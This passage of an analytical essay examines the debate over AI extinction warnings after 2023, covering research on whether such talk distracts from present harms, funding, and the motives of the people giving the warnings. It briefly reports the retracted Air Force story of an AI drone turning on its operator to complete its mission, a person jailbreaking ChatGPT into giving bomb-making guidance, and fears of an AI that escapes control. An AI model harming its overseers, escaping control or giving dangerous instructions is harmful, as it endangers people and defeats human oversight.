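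Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that if the signers believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signers believed, as the three suspected, that runaway AI was a long way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict, then more urgent risks should come first.

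Brauner and Chan defend a third possibility, that a danger can be decades away and still need work now if the work takes decades. Hinton expected AI to surpass people's cognitive abilities broadly within five to 20 years, and they thought 20 years was little time to build the complex global governance that such AI would require. Climate policy already plans decades ahead, and preparing for the weather of 2050 doesn't require ignoring this year's air pollution.

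Lazar, Howard and Narayanan came close to agreeing with Hendrycks. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and also be ready for new ones, and they said extreme future risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI" to exist, a question his reply doesn't address.

Hendrycks accepts much of the argument about rogue humans, since malicious use was on his own list of urgent risks. But he doesn't say what a regulator should put first when forced to choose, which is what these critics were asking. Their argument also misses harms that involve neither a rogue machine nor a rogue human. The hospital algorithm caused harm while everyone used it as intended, and a much more capable system could go wrong in the same way.

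### Vox prints a dissent

In the weeks after the Statement, the views of Future Perfect's writers were closer to Hendrycks's than to Whittaker's, though Matthews ranked biased algorithms as the more immediate danger. Asterisk's editors took the same side in *Why Worry?* (2023), their introduction to the issue that carried Piper's guide. They insisted that their subject was not a distraction and that they also worried about privacy, inequality and jobs.

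In July, Vox published *Panic about overhyped AI risk* by Kaushik and Korda, two outsiders who thought the coverage had gone wrong. They began with a mistake that Vox itself had helped to spread. At the start of June, many outlets reported that the US Air Force had run a simulation in which an AI drone tried to kill its human operator for keeping it from completing its mission. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, had described the simulation at a conference. After the story went viral, a spokesperson told Air Force Times (*Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023) that no such simulation had taken place and that it was a "hypothetical thought experiment". According to Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (2023), Hamilton said he "misspoke", though he still thought the scenario possible.

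Kaushik and Korda accepted that AI could be dangerous. One of them had tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make a fertilizer bomb and then how to turn it into a dirty bomb with radioactive material. They objected to a "calorie-free media panic" in which experts, including some they deeply admired, kept likening AI to nuclear weapons or pandemics. They feared that lawmakers who learned about AI this way would write bad laws that addressed neither immediate nor catastrophic threats. Someone who took extinction very seriously could share this complaint, unlike Gebru's or Whittaker's.

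They agreed with much of what Matthews had written about nuclear weapons days earlier. They added that only states control these weapons, while private citizens can easily use AI, so rules made for nuclear weapons won't fit AI. They objected mainly to the kind of journalism that had repeated the drone story.

The story supports the critics' complaint about attention. Reporters and readers already knew this plot, and an invented example of it spread around the world before the Air Force corrected it. Even people who feared extinction found it embarrassing. In *AI #15*, a newsletter from the safety side, the writer admitted that everyone had spent a day discussing a story that sounded "too perfect" to be true. The story doesn't show whether a drone could behave the way it describes, since a thought experiment can be sound without anyone having run it.

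## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

In the summer of 2023, many people on both sides made claims about whether talk of extinction was crowding out attention to present harms, but few offered data. Bristow and colleagues later urged both camps to test such claims wherever they could, since reliable evidence leaves less room for disagreement. By 2026 there was reasonable evidence about the attention of ordinary readers, but much less about lawmakers, the motives of company heads, or the independence of the journalists who passed on the warning.

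### Does extinction talk distract?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Their three online experiments, run from February to June 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

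Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. The third study asked for all three ratings. If the distraction claim is right about ordinary readers, people who had just read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

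The extinction headlines mostly didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The third study found increases of 0.25 and 0.12 points, respectively, though the smaller one was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance.

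One result favored the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. In the third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi are right that the evidence for distraction isn't consistent. A critic might fairly say that one of the two studies nearly showed a distraction effect, but the larger study is the better guide.

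Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, because hardly anyone who thought about it would say that a catastrophe for all humanity matters about as much as biased software. The ratings are a rough measure of concern, since the scale's maximum of ten may have been too low to show the difference, or people may have answered without picturing what the words meant.

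These ratings are a rougher measure of attention. Someone can rate every harm on a list nine out of ten but can't spend most of her time on each, and the distraction claim is about how people spend their time. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also weak exposure compared with months of news coverage. Hoes drew a suitably narrow conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to the ones they already face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

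Extinction risk may also not hold the public's attention long enough to displace other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organizations that want the public to push for AI governance, so they are giving practical advice to their own side.

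The best evidence about lawmakers and funders is what they did after the Statement. Five months later, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who had studied facial recognition with Timnit Gebru and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organizers said that existing national and international processes could best handle bias and misinformation. That division of labor is defensible, but a critic would expect roughly the same explanation from an official who was trying to change the subject.

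Funders also kept supporting the AI ethics camp. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The same month it gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, which was more per year than its previous grant. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may reflect what they thought before the spring.

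The critics became better known. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time extinction was in the news. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their organizations held steady or rose. A simple statistical model that tries to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally gives effects on those searches that are mostly indistinguishable from zero. The clearest exceptions were that more interest in extinction went with fewer searches about copyright and more about Bender.

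Most environmentalists think climate change and dying birds are both real problems, but many of Gebru's allies don't believe AI could cause human extinction. This weakens the comparison some people draw with environmentalism, where few complain that climate change distracts from dying birds.

All of these figures compare the period after the warnings with the period before. The distraction claim is about what would have happened without the warnings, which is harder to know. Interest in all aspects of AI rose sharply in 2023, so present harms could have received more attention than the year before but less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The record does rule out the cruder predictions that regulators would forget about bias and that grants to ethicists would end.

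AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but that these risks get outsized money and influence. It puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. As an example of that influence, it says that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

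This evidence, of a sort that survey experiments miss, does show access. It doesn't show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result, or that the $336 million would otherwise have gone to people like Gebru, since a foundation that cares about extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead.

Loi and colleagues also make a philosophical argument that effective altruists multiply the probability of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and that the product outweighs any present concern, including human rights. They say work on near-term risks and work on long-term risks could in theory support each other, but not while one framework is "designed to override the other." This argument, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, has little force against someone who thinks the probability of extinction is high. A one-in-ten chance of killing the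 eight billion people now alive comes to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

They also argue that violations of human rights might erode democracy, and that eroded democracies might fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They think this chain of events is about as plausible as a misaligned AI and gets far less attention from people who worry about the long term. If they are right, someone who cares only about extinction still has reason to fund some of Gebru's work.

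Bristow and colleagues would object to describing the dispute as two camps competing for the same money. They list other groups with a stake in the argument, including open-source developers, security professionals, investors, and people outside the rich countries. People also disagree on many separate questions, such as whether AI companies hold too much power and whether recent progress is a real leap, and someone's answer to one doesn't determine their answer to the next. Political allies disagree too. In September 2026 two left-wing American magazines took opposite sides within two days of each other. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) then called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage.

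The two-camp picture still fits one disagreement, which is over how likely an AI that nobody can control is. Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel stems from this question, to which the typical ethicist and the typical alignment researcher give very different answers.

To settle the question for institutions, a researcher would have to follow particular ones. She could check whether individual foundations moved money from work on bias to work on extinction risk after 2023 or found new money for it, and whether the lawmakers who heard most about extinction risk spent fewer hearings on present harms than similar colleagues. A trial that briefed randomly chosen legislative staff on extinction risk and then tracked what they worked on would be better still.

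### Were the warnings self-serving?

In 2023 the critics suspected that executives had signed the Statement to make their products sound powerful and to influence the rules. The warnings of autumn 2026 are a harder test of this suspicion, because some of the people who issued them had something to lose.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues still at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent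 and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI systems, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

Coxon very likely believed what he wrote. Resigning cost him money. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI and could in principle benefit from hype about AI in general, but accusing OpenAI of acting irresponsibly would be an odd way to raise the value of those shares.

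Two better-known researchers warned of the risk that week. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Hinton's remark adds little because he had said much the same since 2023. Christiano's is more informative because he had been one of the optimists among people who worry about AI risk.

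None of these people ran an AI company, though, and the suspicion was mainly about those who did. Coxon's most useful testimony is that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private. Axios's reporters had also spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. This is secondhand evidence about any particular chief executive. It is also weak evidence of what Sam Altman or Dario Amodei believed when they signed the Statement, since Coxon's three years in the industry began after that.

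Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the resignation by saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published a plan to keep building. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog, concluded that the two men had never really disagreed about the facts. Amodei's behavior fits the explanation Kelsey Piper gave in 2023, that people build something they think might kill them because each believes their own approach is the one that helps. It also fits the explanation that he has found speaking candidly does him little harm. Neither his words nor his actions so far are enough to tell these explanations apart.

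Serious critics now mostly make arguments that don't depend on the executives lying. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) grants that the danger may be real and argues that warnings can be both alarmist and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings that might value them at a trillion dollars. Investors paying that much want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilization could presumably do ordinary office work too. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, says the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to.

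That is plausible for investors and less so for customers. Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular, and telling the public that a product may kill their children seems unlikely to help. His argument also isn't evidence about motives, because he sets them aside and because any honest warning about a powerful product makes it sound powerful.

Bristow and colleagues had already identified other ways that talk of existential risk can benefit companies. It can help them recruit by making the work sound important, and it can keep conversation away from copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues also note that academics with no commercial interest may serve the companies' purposes unintentionally. Some people in the AI ethics camp would settle for the other side acknowledging this, whether or not AI poses an extinction risk, and that seems a small concession.

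Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays controllable, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to care about lost profits. This argument is incomplete, because many of the measures proposed against extinction, such as a pause in training, would cost the companies a great deal well before anyone died.

Gebru still held her view in 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws, and called the result "regulatory capture". The critics Axios mentions make nearly the opposite charge, that the companies are inviting regulation because it would favor the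 firms already on top. Both could be true if the companies want to replace the laws that already bind them with new rules they help write.

People can check Gebru's charge without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing what a company says about extinction with the bills it supports, the bills it tries to weaken, and its position on liability. Establishing motives would require internal messages, which lawsuits sometimes reveal, or a decision in which acting on the fear was expensive. For example, it would be hard to accuse a company head of advertising if they held back a profitable model while competitors released theirs. Coxon has already passed a smaller test of this kind.

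### How independent was Future Perfect?

The same suspicion applies to the journalists, because Future Perfect relied partly on donations and its founding writers had close ties to effective altruism. A reader who learned this after reading Piper's articles might reasonably wonder who funded them.

The Rockefeller Foundation was Future Perfect's first funder, giving $380,000 over 14 months, the foundation's spokesman told Nieman Lab. The EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect, citing Vox's own page for supporters, lists the later major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities on effective altruist principles, so money from the movement did reach the section, though not obviously for its work on AI. The list includes no AI companies, but it covers only major donors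 and does not give amounts or conditions.

Future Perfect's ethics statement, on Vox's author pages, says that grants from foundations and individuals partly fund the section and that editors make their decisions separately from fundraising. It adds that writers may cover organizations they have personally donated to and will disclose those donations where relevant. Vox's site-wide policy, *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026), also says that philanthropic money does not affect editorial independence. These promises come from the organization whose independence is in question, so they are useful mainly as a standard readers can hold it to.

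Future Perfect's writers gave money to causes they believed in, as effective altruists do, and the section managed the conflict of interest by disclosing it. This approach is unusual, since many newsrooms would rather their reporters had no such ties. Disclosure protects a reader of an article about one charity, but it does less for a reader of an article about whether AI might kill everyone, where any conflict would come from the writer sharing a worldview with the people in the story.

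The evidence suggests that donors did not directly interfere with Future Perfect's coverage. 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* describes the section as Rockefeller-funded and "given very little editorial direction", though 80,000 Hours gives career advice to effective altruists and so isn't a neutral source. The timing of Piper's 2018 case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity is more persuasive. She wrote it because she already believed it, and published it within the section's first three months, while Rockefeller was paying for the launch. Neither the grant nor Rockefeller's stated interest in it specifically concerned rogue AI.

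So the better complaint is about selection. A donor who likes what a group of writers already thinks doesn't need to instruct them, and an editor who shares their views may not notice which objections never come up. This concern applies more strongly to Piper's field guide than to anything she wrote for Vox, because some of the people in it worked for Open Philanthropy, the magazine's funder. She may have described them fairly, but a skeptic would still want to know how someone outside the movement would have written the guide.

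Future Perfect probably would not have run Dylan Matthews's skeptical article on AI and nuclear weapons if the section existed to promote the extinction warning. Days later, Vox also printed Kaushik and Korda's attack on the media panic. But Matthews largely shared the premises of the people he disagreed with and differed with them about emphasis, and Kaushik and Korda also took catastrophic risk seriously. Neither article came from someone who thought, as Gebru does, that the whole subject was a mistake.

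Comparing a sample of articles from before and after each grant would show whether the section's emphasis changed with its donors. To test for the subtler kind of dependence, someone could compare Future Perfect's AI coverage from 2018 to 2023 with that of a newspaper with no ties to the movement. They could count how often each quoted people who reject the extinction argument outright, and check whether it let them make their case or quoted them only to rebut them.
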